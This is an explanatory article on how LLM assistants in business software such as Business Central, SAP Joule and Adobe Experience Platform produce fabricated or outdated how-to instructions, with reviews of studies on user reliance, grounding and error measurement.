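# LLM assistants that guide users through business software: fabricated and outdated instructions

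## How an assistant answers a how-to question, and where the answer can go wrong

Companies use business software to keep accounts, buy goods, manage customers and pay staff. These systems are large, and users who know what result they need often do not know which page or button produces it. They used to consult manuals and help sites or ask colleagues. Many software makers now add a chat panel to the application, powered by a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a text plausibly. An *LLM assistant* uses such a model to answer questions about a piece of software, while an *agent* uses one to operate the software.

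A *how-to question* asks for the steps that achieve a result in a particular application. Suppose a company has agreed with one supplier to pay its invoices after 30 days instead of 14, and a purchasing clerk has to record the change in Business Central, Microsoft's accounting and purchasing system for small and medium-sized companies, where suppliers are called vendors. Microsoft's *Set up customers and vendors in cash management* gives the route to a supplier's payment settings: select the search icon, enter "vendors", follow the link, open the supplier's card, expand the Payments section and select "Show more". The clerk then needs to pick the 30-day code in the Payment Terms Code field. According to Microsoft's *Payment Terms Code Field, Vendor Table*, an older reference page, the code stands for a formula that calculates the due date, and the program copies the code onto the supplier's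 purchase invoices.

### What current products offer

The assistant in Business Central answers how-to questions from the official documentation and the help pages of any add-on apps. Users can start a prompt with Find, Explain or Guide, and Microsoft's *Chat with Copilot* gives "How do I post a sales order?" as a sample. Microsoft still labelled the feature a preview in 2026. For its separate line of finance and operations apps, Microsoft lists step-by-step guidance among Copilot's intended uses and tells users to review the generated help before starting the steps. Microsoft names accuracy as one of its evaluation measures but gives no figure.

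Two Microsoft guides to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and Outlook, don't present answering how-to questions as a purpose of the product, though users can still ask them. The sample prompts in the April 2026 guide to Copilot's chat panel are requests for summaries, drafts, charts and forecasts from the user's own material, and none is about where to find a command. *What is Copilot in Excel?* describes an editing mode that changes the workbook directly, so Copilot is an agent in that mode.

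SAP, the German company whose systems run purchasing and finance at many large firms, has an assistant called Joule. SAP's 2026 training material for supplier management sorts Joule's abilities into four types: transactional (create or update a record), navigational (open a page), analytical (chart some data) and informational (answer questions about the product). A clerk who asks Joule to open a supplier's profile needs no written steps, because Joule opens the page. When Joule finds no ready-made action that fits the request, it searches SAP's help site and returns a summary with the top three documents, according to SAP's *Feature Scope Description for Joule* (2025).

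Salesforce, which makes software for managing customers, aims its closest equivalent, Setup with Agentforce, at administrators. The company announced the tool's general release in *Setup with Agentforce Is Now Generally Available* (2026). Users can ask it how to enable a feature, or have it create a field or freeze an account. It asks for confirmation before it acts and, according to Salesforce's *Get to Know Setup with Agentforce*, helps only with tasks the user has permission to do. When the trade site Salesforce Ben asked it a question about permissions, it gave written steps and a link to the help site. It could also look up which permissions particular users held, which a help page doesn't show.

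### From the question to the click

An assistant's answer to a how-to question takes several stages to produce and use. Microsoft says that in its finance and operations apps, Copilot rewrites the question to make it easier to search for, finds relevant pages on Microsoft's documentation site, and has a language model write an answer with citations. The answer also depends on what the model learned in training, and some assistants have information about the interface itself. The user then has to match the written instructions to what is on the screen.

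An assistant can change the task when it rewrites the user's question as a search query. In Business Central, payment terms can be changed on a single invoice or on the supplier's card. Suppose a clerk wants to change a supplier's default terms from 14 days to 30. If the rewritten query is about invoices, the assistant may return instructions for changing a single invoice. The clerk follows them and sees the correct due date on today's invoice. But according to Microsoft's help page on payment terms, a change on the document leaves the default as it was, so the next invoice will fall due after 14 days again.

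A language model's memory is a weak source for menu names because it holds no list of Business Central's controls. Training adjusts the model to assign probabilities to possible next words (strictly, fragments of words), and it writes by repeatedly choosing likely ones. If the real label appeared many times in the right context in the training text, it gets most of the probability. If the label was rare or absent, the probability spreads over plausible names, such as "Vendor Settings" or "Payment Options", because manuals for thousands of other programs put such settings under headings like these. The model then produces one of them, and no part of the process checks whether the control exists. Manuals also rarely say that the writer doesn't know the next step, so the model is unlikely to generate such an admission unless further training makes it likelier. The "Zigzag" menu option in the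 PowerPoint and Excel experiment of the next section was invented in this way. Such output is called hallucination, which Salesforce's *Less Hallucinations, More Trust* defines as a model confidently generating "false, misleading, or entirely fabricated information".

The usual remedy is *grounding*, in which developers give the model material about the actual software and require it to base its answer on that material. Most products do this through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A search engine ranks passages from a document collection by relevance to the question, and the program adds the best ones to the model's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The model can then copy the real label from those passages. Microsoft's *Responsible AI FAQ for Chat with Copilot (preview)* (2024) describes the Business Central assistant as a tool that "simply summarizes"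 whatever matching paragraphs it finds. For add-on apps, the search starts from a help address that the publisher has stored in the app. The blog post *Dynamics 365 Business Central prepare your extensions to support the Copilot Chat* (2025) describes a further step, in which Copilot verifies that the answer comes from the search results.

Such a check compares the answer only with the documents, so it can't detect when they no longer match the software. A faithful summary of an outdated help page will also be outdated, and the citation will make it look more trustworthy. In guidance for its customer service product, Microsoft warns that Copilot depends on up-to-date knowledge articles and that without them users are more likely to get answers that are not factual. The search can also miss the right page or find one for a different product. Even with retrieval, an assistant may still draw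 on the model's memory. In the finance and operations apps, Microsoft lets administrators add general answers, which can use the language model's own information and the web. Copilot turns to these after exhausting the company's custom sources, but the model's memory is unlikely to fill gaps in those sources about the company's own procedures.

Some systems add an *interface model*, a machine-readable description of the application's pages, its controls and the moves between them. Others read the *live state*, which is what the user's screen currently shows, including which buttons are greyed out. An interface model can keep the assistant from citing a button that does not exist, provided someone keeps the model current. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), a survey of programs that operate software through its screens, reports that earlier scripts for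 this purpose needed frequent manual updates whenever layouts or workflows changed. Live state does not need such updates, but it covers only the present screen, and the clerk's question is usually about a page that is not open yet.

The model then writes the steps. Even with the right passage in its input, it can drop a step, swap two steps, or join two passages with an invented connection. Finally, the clerk has to find each label. Business Central has both a Payment Terms page, where a company defines its codes, and a Payment Terms Code field on each supplier's card. A clerk who confuses them might open the page and change the 14-day code itself to 30 days. Every control the clerk used would exist, but new invoices for every other supplier and customer on that code would get the wrong due date.

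### Kinds of error

A *fabricated instruction* names a control, feature or rule that the software has never had. An *outdated instruction* was right for an earlier version but is wrong for the user's. They look the same to a user who cannot find a button, but their causes differ. Fabricated instructions usually come from the model making up details it lacks, and outdated ones from old text in the training data or the help pages.

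SAP's software provides a clear example of outdated instructions. Its users often open a screen by typing a short code, and the code for changing a supplier's record used to be XK02. SAP (2018) lists XK02 among the codes that are not available in its newer system, S/4HANA, where a single screen with the code BP replaces them. An assistant that learned from years of older manuals could easily suggest XK02 today. Milder cases appear within a single company's help site. Microsoft's page on payment terms begins with "Search (Alt+Q)", while an older copy, *Set up payment terms*, tells the user to choose an icon. Microsoft's page on registering suppliers describes the icon as a lightbulb that opens a feature called Tell Me. Most clerks would probably find the search box from any of the three pages.

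An answer with a *missing step* contains only correct instructions, but following them does not produce the intended result. If the company has no 30-day code yet, someone must create it and then assign it to the supplier. If the answer covers only creating the code, the supplier stays on 14 days.

Other steps are correct, but for a different edition, role or configuration from the user's. SAP sells S/4HANA Cloud in public and private editions, and says that Joule's answers draw on separate documentation for each. A step may also send a clerk to a page that only an administrator can open. Or it may ignore the company's own configuration, which no public help page describes. After moving to S/4HANA, the University of Toronto replaced the old code for creating a supplier with its own code, ZBPV. An answer that correctly followed SAP's documentation would send the university's staff to BP instead.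 A company can reduce this problem by adding its own documents, and SAP's *How to Interact with Joule* lists company-specific information among the sources Joule searches.

The last kind of error is giving steps in reply to an *impossible request*, a request for something the software cannot do. Suppose the clerk asks how to set up payment terms for paying a supplier in two instalments. Microsoft explains that payment terms in the base version of Business Central do not support partial payments, so users must use the prepayments feature instead. Some countries' versions do support partial payments through payment terms. The assistant should therefore give the steps if the clerk has one of those versions, and otherwise say that payment terms cannot do this and suggest prepayments. *Abstention*, where the assistant replies that it does not know or that the task is impossible, can also be an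 error. SAP's support note *Joule configuration checking when it cannot return the response* covers installations in which Joule answers "I cannot" or falls back on help text even though the company has connected it to the product. The note directs administrators to check the configuration.

### Why long procedures fail more often

The more steps an answer has, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each step is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, all *n* steps are right with probability *pⁿ*. At 0.95 per step, an eight-step answer is entirely right with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, so about one answer in three contains an error. A fourteen-step answer is more likely than not to contain one. At 0.99 per step, the probability of getting all eight steps right rises to 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92. To get 95% of eight-step procedures entirely right, an assistant needs to get each step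 right about 99.4% of the time.

Real errors are not independent, and they often share a cause. If the search finds the page for the wrong edition, for example, most of the steps will be wrong together. For an eight-step procedure in which each step is right 95% of the time, the share of answers with no errors can be anywhere from 60% to 95%, depending on how the errors cluster. It is 95% if the errors all fall in the same 5% of answers, which are wrong throughout, and 60% if no answer contains more than one error. Independent errors would give 66%. A published per-step accuracy is therefore little use for judging long procedures unless we also know how the errors cluster.

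Users also repair mistakes. If the clerk notices and corrects half of the wrong steps, the effective rate per step rises from 0.95 to 0.975, and the chance of finishing all eight correctly rises from 66% to about 82% if the steps are independent. *Answer accuracy*, how well the instructions match a correct procedure, therefore differs from *task completion*, how much of the work the user gets done with the assistant's help. Task completion usually means the share of tasks, or of users, that reach the end, as in the 82% here. A finer measure is the share of steps carried out within each task, which counts partial progress. Software can also make up for an outdated instruction. At the University of Toronto, the old code XK02 redirects to the new BP screen, so staff who follow the old instruction still reach the right place.

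Users recover more often when they can see the error. If the assistant names a button that does not exist, the clerk notices at once and can search, rephrase the question or ask a colleague. But the software accepts a change to the terms on one invoice, or a new definition of the 14-day code for everyone, without warning, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a payment goes out on the wrong day.

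## An experiment with PowerPoint and Excel: wrong steps that users did not spot

Users do not always recognise an invented button as the assistant's mistake. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) watched 16 people follow assistants' instructions and found that many blamed themselves when the steps did not work. Most participants were recruited through university mailing lists, and none was an expert in machine learning. Ten had used ChatGPT before, though never for tasks like these. Seven used PowerPoint and Excel often, and the rest used them occasionally.

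### Two assistants and four tasks

Each participant worked with two assistants. One was plain GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The other, SoftAIBot, was GPT-4 with document retrieval and prompt advice added. It searched the software's documentation for passages close in meaning to the user's question. After each question, a pop-up suggested how to phrase it better and offered a rewritten version.

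Participants did one PowerPoint task and one Excel task with each assistant, in varying order. One PowerPoint task was to build an animated project timeline, and one Excel task was to predict sales from income by linear regression and chart the result. The researchers chose long tasks so that people would need to ask the assistant further questions.

The researchers first established a correct sequence of steps and the right features for each task. The experimenter, in consultation with the co-authors, then scored the assistants' answers against this reference. They also used it to score the users, counting completed steps rather than whole tasks. Task accuracy measured how well users picked out the right feature from the answer and applied it. Khurana and colleagues do not mention hiding from the raters which assistant had produced an answer, so the raters' expectations may have influenced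 the scores.

| Measure | SoftAIBot | Plain GPT-4 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy, PowerPoint | 64.4% | 37.5% | 0.0006 |
| Answer accuracy, Excel | 65.7% | 45% | 0.0011 |
| Task completion, PowerPoint | 45% | 35% | 0.28 |
| Task completion, Excel | 55% | 40% | 0.07 |
| Task accuracy, PowerPoint | 31.3% | 17.2% | 0.10 |
| Task accuracy, Excel | not given | not given | 0.06 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two assistants were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

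SoftAIBot's answers were clearly better, but about a third of their content was still wrong. Plain GPT-4 often referred to features that did not exist. SoftAIBot sometimes did too, and it did not always explain where to find a function in the menus. Only five of the 16 participants used the prompt advice, so most of the improvement probably came from the documentation, though the experiment did not test the two separately.

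No participant finished a task with either assistant. The most anyone completed was 75% of the steps, in an Excel task with SoftAIBot, and in every condition at least one person completed no steps. Yet after the PowerPoint tasks, 12 of the 16 participants considered SoftAIBot's help accurate, and eight considered plain GPT-4's help accurate, though its answers had scored 37.5%.

### The missing Zigzag option

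Participant P15 wanted a PowerPoint shape to move from the top of the slide to the lower middle and back up, "almost like a zigzag". Plain GPT-4 gave six steps. The first four were to open the slide, insert a shape, go to the Animations tab and open the Add Motion Path window. The fifth was to scroll down, select the zigzag option and click OK. The sixth explained how to adjust the path.

According to Khurana and colleagues, the application had no zigzag option. Microsoft's programming reference for PowerPoint does list a zigzag motion path, so the option may have been missing only from P15's version. The step would then have been correct for another version rather than fabricated, but P15 was stuck either way. The answer's opening line mentioned custom path animations, which let users draw a route by hand, but none of its six steps explained how to draw one.

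P15 could not find the menu item and wondered why it was the user's job to find it. P15 still trusted the assistant, telling the researchers, "I [will] doubt myself before doubting AI".

Ten of the 16 participants could not match wrong instructions to anything in the application and formed a false idea of its menus. Six suspected that the assistant was describing a different version of the software, a sensible guess when a button is missing. Only three recognised that a language model does not always give factual information. This last figure comes from what participants said about such models in general. It is not a detection rate, because the researchers did not report how many wrong steps each person saw and how many they identified.

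Participants struggled to locate menu options even when an answer was accurate, and one asked for screenshots. This helps explain why they blamed themselves, since someone who often overlooks real buttons can't tell much from failing to find one. Suppose that one step in ten names a control that does not exist, and that a novice overlooks 30% of real controls. When the novice fails to find a control, the probability that it does not exist is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 27%. For an expert who overlooks only 2% of real controls, the probability is about 85%. The novice is therefore usually right to suspect a personal mistake, but will also keep searching for controls that don't exist.

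### Did the better answers help?

Average task completion was higher with SoftAIBot in both applications, by 10 percentage points in PowerPoint and 15 in Excel. An experiment with 16 people can easily miss effects of this size. The reported figures imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −9 to +29 points for PowerPoint and −1 to +31 points for Excel, so the results are compatible with no benefit but also with a gain of about 30 points. Khurana and colleagues concluded that more accurate answers affected neither task completion nor task accuracy, which is a firmer conclusion than their data support.

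The statistical tests may also have been weaker than necessary. Everyone used both assistants, so the natural choice is a paired test, which compares each person's two scores. Khurana and colleagues describe one of their tests as paired. A paired test on 16 people has 15 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on how many observations are independent. But the paper reports values between about 21 and 30, which fit an unpaired test that treats the scores as coming from 32 different people.

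The choice matters if people who did well with one assistant also tended to do well with the other, because pairing removes this shared variation. If the scores vary about equally with both assistants, pairing raises the test statistic for Excel completion from 1.9 to 1.9/√(1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between each person's two scores. The threshold for significance with 15 degrees of freedom is 2.13, so the result would be significant if *r* were above about 0.2. Khurana and colleagues do not report *r*, and it could be lower than 0.2, since people did different tasks with each assistant. Even if it were higher, one significant result among four tests would be modest evidence.

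Better answers probably helped somewhat, but task completion improved less than answer accuracy. In PowerPoint, accuracy rose by 27 points and completion by 10. Part of the gap may come from the questions people asked. Ten participants began with a generic question about how to do the task, and 11 had trouble describing what they wanted in the software's terms. Two participants broke the task into parts, asked SoftAIBot about one feature at a time, and got the answers they needed. Time may have mattered too, because participants had about an hour for four tasks, four questionnaires and an interview.

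The researchers also concluded that users could not tell the difference in quality between the two assistants, but the evidence is mixed. For PowerPoint, 14 of the 16 participants trusted SoftAIBot and only four trusted plain GPT-4 (p = 0.006), although the difference for Excel was not significant. Nine participants also began to doubt plain GPT-4 because they found its answers vague. Many participants therefore preferred the better assistant, but their reasons had little to do with whether its steps were correct. They praised SoftAIBot's clear format and small steps, which a wrong answer can also have.

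### Newer models

These error rates are out of date, as several generations of models have replaced the GPT-4 of 2023. No later study appears to have had experts score a newer model's instructions for office software and users then follow them. Such tests are laborious, because someone has to check each step in the software. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, built a test of 7,000 how-to procedures from web pages but left out those that involve a software interface, which they considered difficult to verify without running the software and "brittle to UI changes over time". In the subjects they included, such as cooking and law, procedures with more steps were consistently harder for the models.

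Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent measurement in *From Struggle to Success*. They built AskEase, an assistant based on GPT-5 for blind people who use a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud. AskEase retrieves documentation and receives a screenshot. Two of the researchers, both beginners with screen readers, turned off their displays and followed its instructions in 45 tasks across 12 Windows applications. They completed 18 tasks (40%) after a single question. When they got stuck, they could request revised instructions up to three times, which brought the total to 43 tasks (96%). One of the two tasks they could not complete was drawing a red circle in Paint, which requires dragging with a mouse.

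A correct step can still fail for someone working by ear and keyboard, so the 40% does not measure answer accuracy. But AskEase did give some wrong instructions, including nonexistent menu paths and incorrect keyboard shortcuts for turning on Chrome's "Do Not Track" setting. The developers had told the model to state its uncertainty instead of guessing. Chen and colleagues attribute such errors to gaps in the documentation they had supplied.

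They also ran an experiment with 12 blind participants in Word or Excel. Each person had 20 minutes for two tasks with AskEase and 20 minutes for two tasks with their usual tools. For eight of them, those tools were chat assistants such as Gemini. The participants completed 18 of 24 tasks with AskEase and six of 24 with their own tools, a significant difference (p < 0.001). One participant had forgotten to tell a chat assistant which application she was using, and it gave her instructions for three or four text editors.

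Better help therefore raised task completion in this experiment, but more accurate answers may not have been the main reason. AskEase gave blind users keyboard commands instead of telling them to click, let them step through the instructions without leaving the document, and could revise a step that had failed. In the researchers' own trial, more than half of the completed tasks relied on revised instructions.

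*GUI Knowledge Bench* (2025), by Shi, Yu and colleagues, tests what models know about interfaces with 3,483 multiple-choice and yes/no questions about screenshots from 292 applications. The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 73.3% correctly, and GPT-5-Chat 71.0%. Scores varied widely by type of question. o3 picked the right order for a procedure's scrambled steps 95.5% of the time and identified what a marked button or icon does in 84% of cases, but it correctly judged from screenshots whether a task was complete only 69% of the time. In one case, o3, GPT-5-Chat and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all said that the user had removed a particular app from the Mac's Dock, when a different app had disappeared.

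These questions are easier than writing instructions in one important respect. The model sees the screen and chooses among options someone else wrote, so it cannot invent a menu name. A high score for ordering steps shows that a model knows how procedures usually run, but P15's answer also had a sensible order. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

Small differences in wording can affect whether a model says that it has no information. *Method-Based Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trial with a made-up program called SuHongKey. GPT-4o typically replied that it could find no documentation when asked how to create a project in SuHongKey, but tended to write a detailed guide when asked how to "re-create" one. The word "re-create" implies that a project already exists, and therefore that the program does. The trial was a demonstration on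 a model from 2024, and the paper gives no error rate.

Agents can make a similar mistake. In one *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) case, an agent had to sort a business service catalogue by a column called "Heavy shoulder", which did not exist. The agent treated an element on the page as the column's header and clicked on it.

### What helps people notice a wrong answer

Wrong answers are harder to notice when the result looks finished, as when a faulty database query runs without an error message. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), people with access to a language model completed 32 of 43 debugging tasks, but accepted a wrong result in nine of those 32.

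Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested what makes people more sceptical. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight difficult yes/no general-knowledge questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

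| What came with Theta's answer | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But when Theta was wrong, fewer than a third of participants got the answer right under any condition. This is partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help.

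According to these figures, users make the most correct decisions with sources alone if the assistant is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, they do better with sources and an explanation, because the gain from the explanation on right answers outweighs the loss on wrong ones.

Participants were also right more often when Theta's explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself (30.3% of cases) than when it was consistent (16.7%). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, and the questions concerned may have differed from the rest in other ways.

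An assistant could support its how-to answers by linking to the help page, but many users would ignore the link. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, though this may be because more careful people click on links. The linked pages were mostly accurate, so links to outdated help pages may be less useful.

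An assistant could also try to detect when a user is stuck and offer a correction. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, tested this with 67.5 hours of recordings of novices using ten applications, including PowerPoint and Excel. Eight models judged from the screen alone whether the user needed help and, if so, what kind. No model exceeded 55.0% accuracy. When the researchers added a description of what the user was doing and trying to achieve, the weakest model improved the most, by 50 percentage points.

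## Answers drawn from product documentation: Adobe's AI Assistant

SoftAIBot's better answers came from searching the documentation of two office programs. Adobe has the same task on a much larger scale with Adobe Experience Platform, which companies use to collect customer data and group customers for marketing. *From Documents to Dialogue* (Mukherjee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the platform's documentation runs to more than 17,000 pages and that users struggle to find the passage they need.

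The platform has an assistant in a side panel, and Adobe divides the assistant's questions from users into two kinds. The assistant answers product knowledge questions, such as "How can I export this dataset?", from the documentation. It answers operational questions, such as "How many datasets do I have?", from a record of the customer's own objects, which Adobe updates every 24 hours. A newer version can also carry out multi-step tasks, which makes it partly an agent. The published evaluations date from 2024 and early 2025 and cover only the assistant's answers, not these tasks.

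### From pages to a knowledge graph

Adobe's production system used ordinary retrieval, which turned the question and the documents into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings. It then gave the language model the documents whose vectors were closest to the question's. Mukherjee and colleagues thought this search could miss connections between concepts, so they added a *knowledge graph*, which stores facts as named links between concepts, called nodes. Each fact is a triple, such as (segment, classifies, customer data), where a segment is a group of customers.

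They built the graph one document at a time:

1. A program strips the page of images, videos, scripts and links, and a language model summarises the remaining text.
2. The model receives the summary and a list of the concepts found so far, and names the concepts on this page. The program discards any that match an existing concept exactly or closely.
3. The model receives the concepts and the document, and proposes relations between them.
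4. The model rates its confidence in each triple from 0 to 1, and the program drops those below 0.6. A vague triple such as (batch processing, enhances, memory) might score low.
5. The program stores the address of the source page with each triple, so that users can check it.

When a user asks a question, the system finds the single best-matching triple and adds it to the question before a language model writes the answer. Mukherjee and colleagues call the triple "additional context", so the model presumably still receives the retrieved documents too, though they do not say so. It would need them for a how-to question, because a triple cannot hold a sequence of steps, the summary may omit button names as unnecessary detail, and the screenshots are gone.

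### What the graph can find

Mukherjee and colleagues give no how-to example, but *KaPQA* (Eppalapally, Dangi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system for Photoshop and Acrobat, Adobe's PDF editor. One of that system's triples, (rotation handle, rotate, text box), came from a help page about editing text.

If an Acrobat user asks how to turn some words sideways, a keyword search for "turn", "words" and "sideways" may miss a page about rotating text boxes. A vector search handles synonyms better. But if only one sentence of a long passage covers rotating text boxes, it has little influence on the passage's vector, and instructions for turning whole pages may rank higher. The triple for that fact has its own vector, so the search can match it directly.

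The search returns many triples, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. The model then uses the rest to rewrite the question, perhaps as "How do I rotate a text box with the rotation handle?" Searching the documents with the rewritten question gives a better chance of finding the right page.

On the Acrobat questions, the gain was tiny:

| Search method | Right page among the top three results |
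|---|---|
| Keywords | 41.2% |
| Vectors | 73.6% |
| Vectors, question rewritten without triples | 70.2% |
| Vectors, question rewritten with unfiltered triples | 65.7% |
| Vectors, question rewritten with filtered triples | 74.7% |
| Vectors, question rewritten with triples from the right page | 80.7% |

The test had about 110 questions, so the search succeeded on roughly one more question with filtered triples than with vectors alone. Unfiltered triples made the search worse, probably because irrelevant ones pulled the rewritten question towards the wrong page. The last row is an upper limit, since the right page is not known in advance in real use. Even in that case, the search failed for about a fifth of the questions.

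More than half of the questions, such as "resize jpg in Acrobat", were short and left the user's intent unclear, which made it hard to search for answers. The answers averaged 4.7 steps, and Eppalapally and colleagues point out that one wrong step can make the whole answer useless.

### Relevance on real questions

Mukherjee and colleagues report a much larger benefit for Experience Platform. They took 100 real user questions about segments, and Adobe's experts rated how relevant the production system's answers were. To avoid rating every new answer by hand, the researchers used a language model, whose judgments agreed with the experts' in 85% of cases.

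| Rating | Production system | With the knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 52 | 25 |
| Moderately relevant | 31 | 53 |
| Fully relevant | 17 | 32 |

The second column adds to 110, although there were only 100 questions. If one of its three counts is ten too high and the others are right, irrelevant answers fell from 52 to between 15 and 25, and fully relevant answers rose from 17 to between 22 and 32. The drop in irrelevant answers is large either way, but the rise in fully relevant ones could be as small as five.

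The graph may have helped more here than in Acrobat because about half of the production assistant's answers about segments were irrelevant, whereas vector search already found the right page for most Acrobat questions. The result may not carry over to the platform's other topics, or to how-to questions in particular.

Relevance is also a weak test of whether instructions are correct. The experts gave their top rating to answers that completely addressed the question, and an answer can do that while naming a button that does not exist. The researchers also compared the vectors of the new answers with those of fully relevant ones and found an average similarity of 0.89, where 1 means identical. One wrong menu name in a long answer would hardly affect that figure.

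### Error rates in real use

Maharaj, Qian and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* that an early version of the assistant had an error rate of over 50%. Customers did not seem to notice how high it was. Their feedback was also too sparse to reveal it, because 76% of interactions received no rating and about 30% of the ratings came from one person.

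The team began sorting errors by what the user could do about them. In the most serious class, severity 0, the answer looks right but is wrong. Severity 1 and 2 answers look wrong, but only at severity 2 can the user get a better one, for instance by rephrasing the question. An invented menu item is severity 0 when the user reads the answer, but may become severity 1 or 2 once the user looks for it in the menu.

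Some severity 0 errors came from the assistant answering questions outside its scope. Adobe added a classifier to reject these questions. Its precision was 90%, so about one in ten of the questions it rejected was one the assistant should have answered. Adobe could not quickly improve the classifier, so it let users override a rejection by repeating the question with "ask anyway" in front.

Adobe made the assistant generally available in June 2024. Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues (2025) set a goal of fewer than 5% severity 0 errors in *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant*, but do not report whether the assistant met it. Human annotators grade a sample of real answers by working through a series of narrow questions, and experts settle their disagreements. Other experts inside the company try to provoke errors with difficult questions. They trace each failure to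 the search, to fabrication by the model or to a gap in the documentation, since each cause needs a different fix.

Adobe also has to keep new features from making the assistant's existing answers worse. It sometimes releases features every other week, according to *Raising the bar with AI Assistant in Adobe Experience Platform* (Krishnan and Maharaj, 2025). Before a release, developers must show that the new version does at least as well as the current one on real questions they did not use during development.

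Usage logs are a poor substitute for this grading. In *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently*, Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku (2026) studied a different assistant, the one in Adobe's design tool Express. They recommend that companies report, as a known blind spot, confident wrong answers that users never check. When a search fails, a model can also answer from memory, and the session then looks successful in the logs.

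### Citation and abstention in EvidenT

Sharma, Yoon and colleagues (2024) trained the model in an earlier Adobe question-answering system to decline to answer when the supplied documents didn't contain the answer. In some of the training examples described in *Retrieval Augmented Generation for Domain-specific Question Answering*, none of the documents was the right one, and the correct reply was "This question cannot be answered at the moment."

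Bloomberg, the financial data company, tried to get the same behaviour through instructions alone. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long pilot in which 55 users asked an assistant about 4,000 questions. The assistant searched internal wikis, policy manuals and product documentation. Bloomberg instructed it to answer only from these documents and cite them, or else reply that it had insufficient information. It still invented web addresses and cited real documents that did not contain the claim.

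EvidenT, the system they built in response, checks the evidence before it writes the answer. A language model first copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents. A program then splits each passage *p* into overlapping sequences of five words, *G*₅(*p*), and calculates what share of them also occurs in the cited document *d*:

overlap = |*G*₅(*p*) ∩ *G*₅(*d*)| / |*G*₅(*p*)|

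The program keeps the whole passage if the overlap is above 0.7, and only the matching part if the overlap is lower but not zero. If nothing matches, it looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents and either corrects the citation or deletes the passage. The model then writes the answer from the remaining passages, with a citation after every sentence. The process takes about 12 seconds, compared with 10 for ordinary retrieval.

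The check is good at catching invented passages but can miss a wrong button name. A passage of 21 words contains 17 five-word sequences, and changing one word affects at most five of them. At least 12 still match, an overlap of at least 0.71, so the program keeps the passage despite the error. One wrong word lowers the overlap even less in longer passages, and the steps in Eppalapally and colleagues' Acrobat answers averaged about 25 words, so a wrong label in a typical step could get through. Language models rarely make such errors when copying, but the model could also change a label when it writes the final answer, and EvidenT does not check that answer against the passages.

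When a user asks how to do something and the documents lack the answer, the instructions require the model to begin with "The documentation does not explicitly state", name what is missing, and then list related details with citations. In Kabra and colleagues' example, a user asks whether they can schedule an automatic replay of missed data every five minutes. The model should reply that the documentation does not state this, and add that an application can request a replay through the appropriate service.

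This wording is a claim about the documentation and leaves open whether the software has the feature. That is sensible, because help pages do not describe everything a program can do. But a user who asks for something impossible does not get a clear no, and may keep looking for a setting that does not exist.

Kabra and colleagues tested EvidenT on about 500 questions from the pilot. For each question, experts had chosen one or more documents that were sufficient to answer it. An answer counted as grounded if it cited at least one of them. These are the results with the larger of two models, Llama 3.3 70B:

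| Method | Grounded answers | Answers citing an address that the search had not returned |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to cite sources | 73% | 18% |
| Instructions to cite a source for every sentence | 71% | 23% |
| EvidenT | 93% | 0% |

With a model about a ninth of the size, EvidenT's groundedness fell to 77%, but the other two methods scored 52% and 47%. EvidenT therefore made citations more reliable with both models. However, the measure is lenient, because an answer that cites at least one suitable document counts as grounded even if it misreports that document or gets another step wrong.

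The test also shows little about abstention. All three methods had the same instruction about missing answers, and the researchers did not score whether the model abstained at the right times. Every question had a document that could answer it, so a system that never abstained would not have been penalized. An answer that wrongly said the documentation did not cover the question, and then cited the right page for a related detail, would have counted as grounded.

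Bloomberg later gave EvidenT to more than 200 users for five months. Its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were 28% better than those for ordinary retrieval, though Kabra and colleagues caution that other differences, such as the interface, may have contributed.

### When a supported answer does not work

A document can support every sentence of an answer even when the steps fail in the user's software. Adobe's sample questions for its assistant include "Why can't I turn on a schema owned by Adobe for profile?" A schema defines the fields in a dataset, and turning it on for profile lets its data feed into the platform's combined profiles of individual customers.

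Suppose a help page says to open the schema and switch on the Profile setting. These steps do not work if the schema belongs to Adobe. If a user with such a schema asks how to switch on the setting, and the assistant repeats the steps and cites the page, an expert would probably still rate the answer fully relevant, and it would count as grounded under EvidenT's measure.

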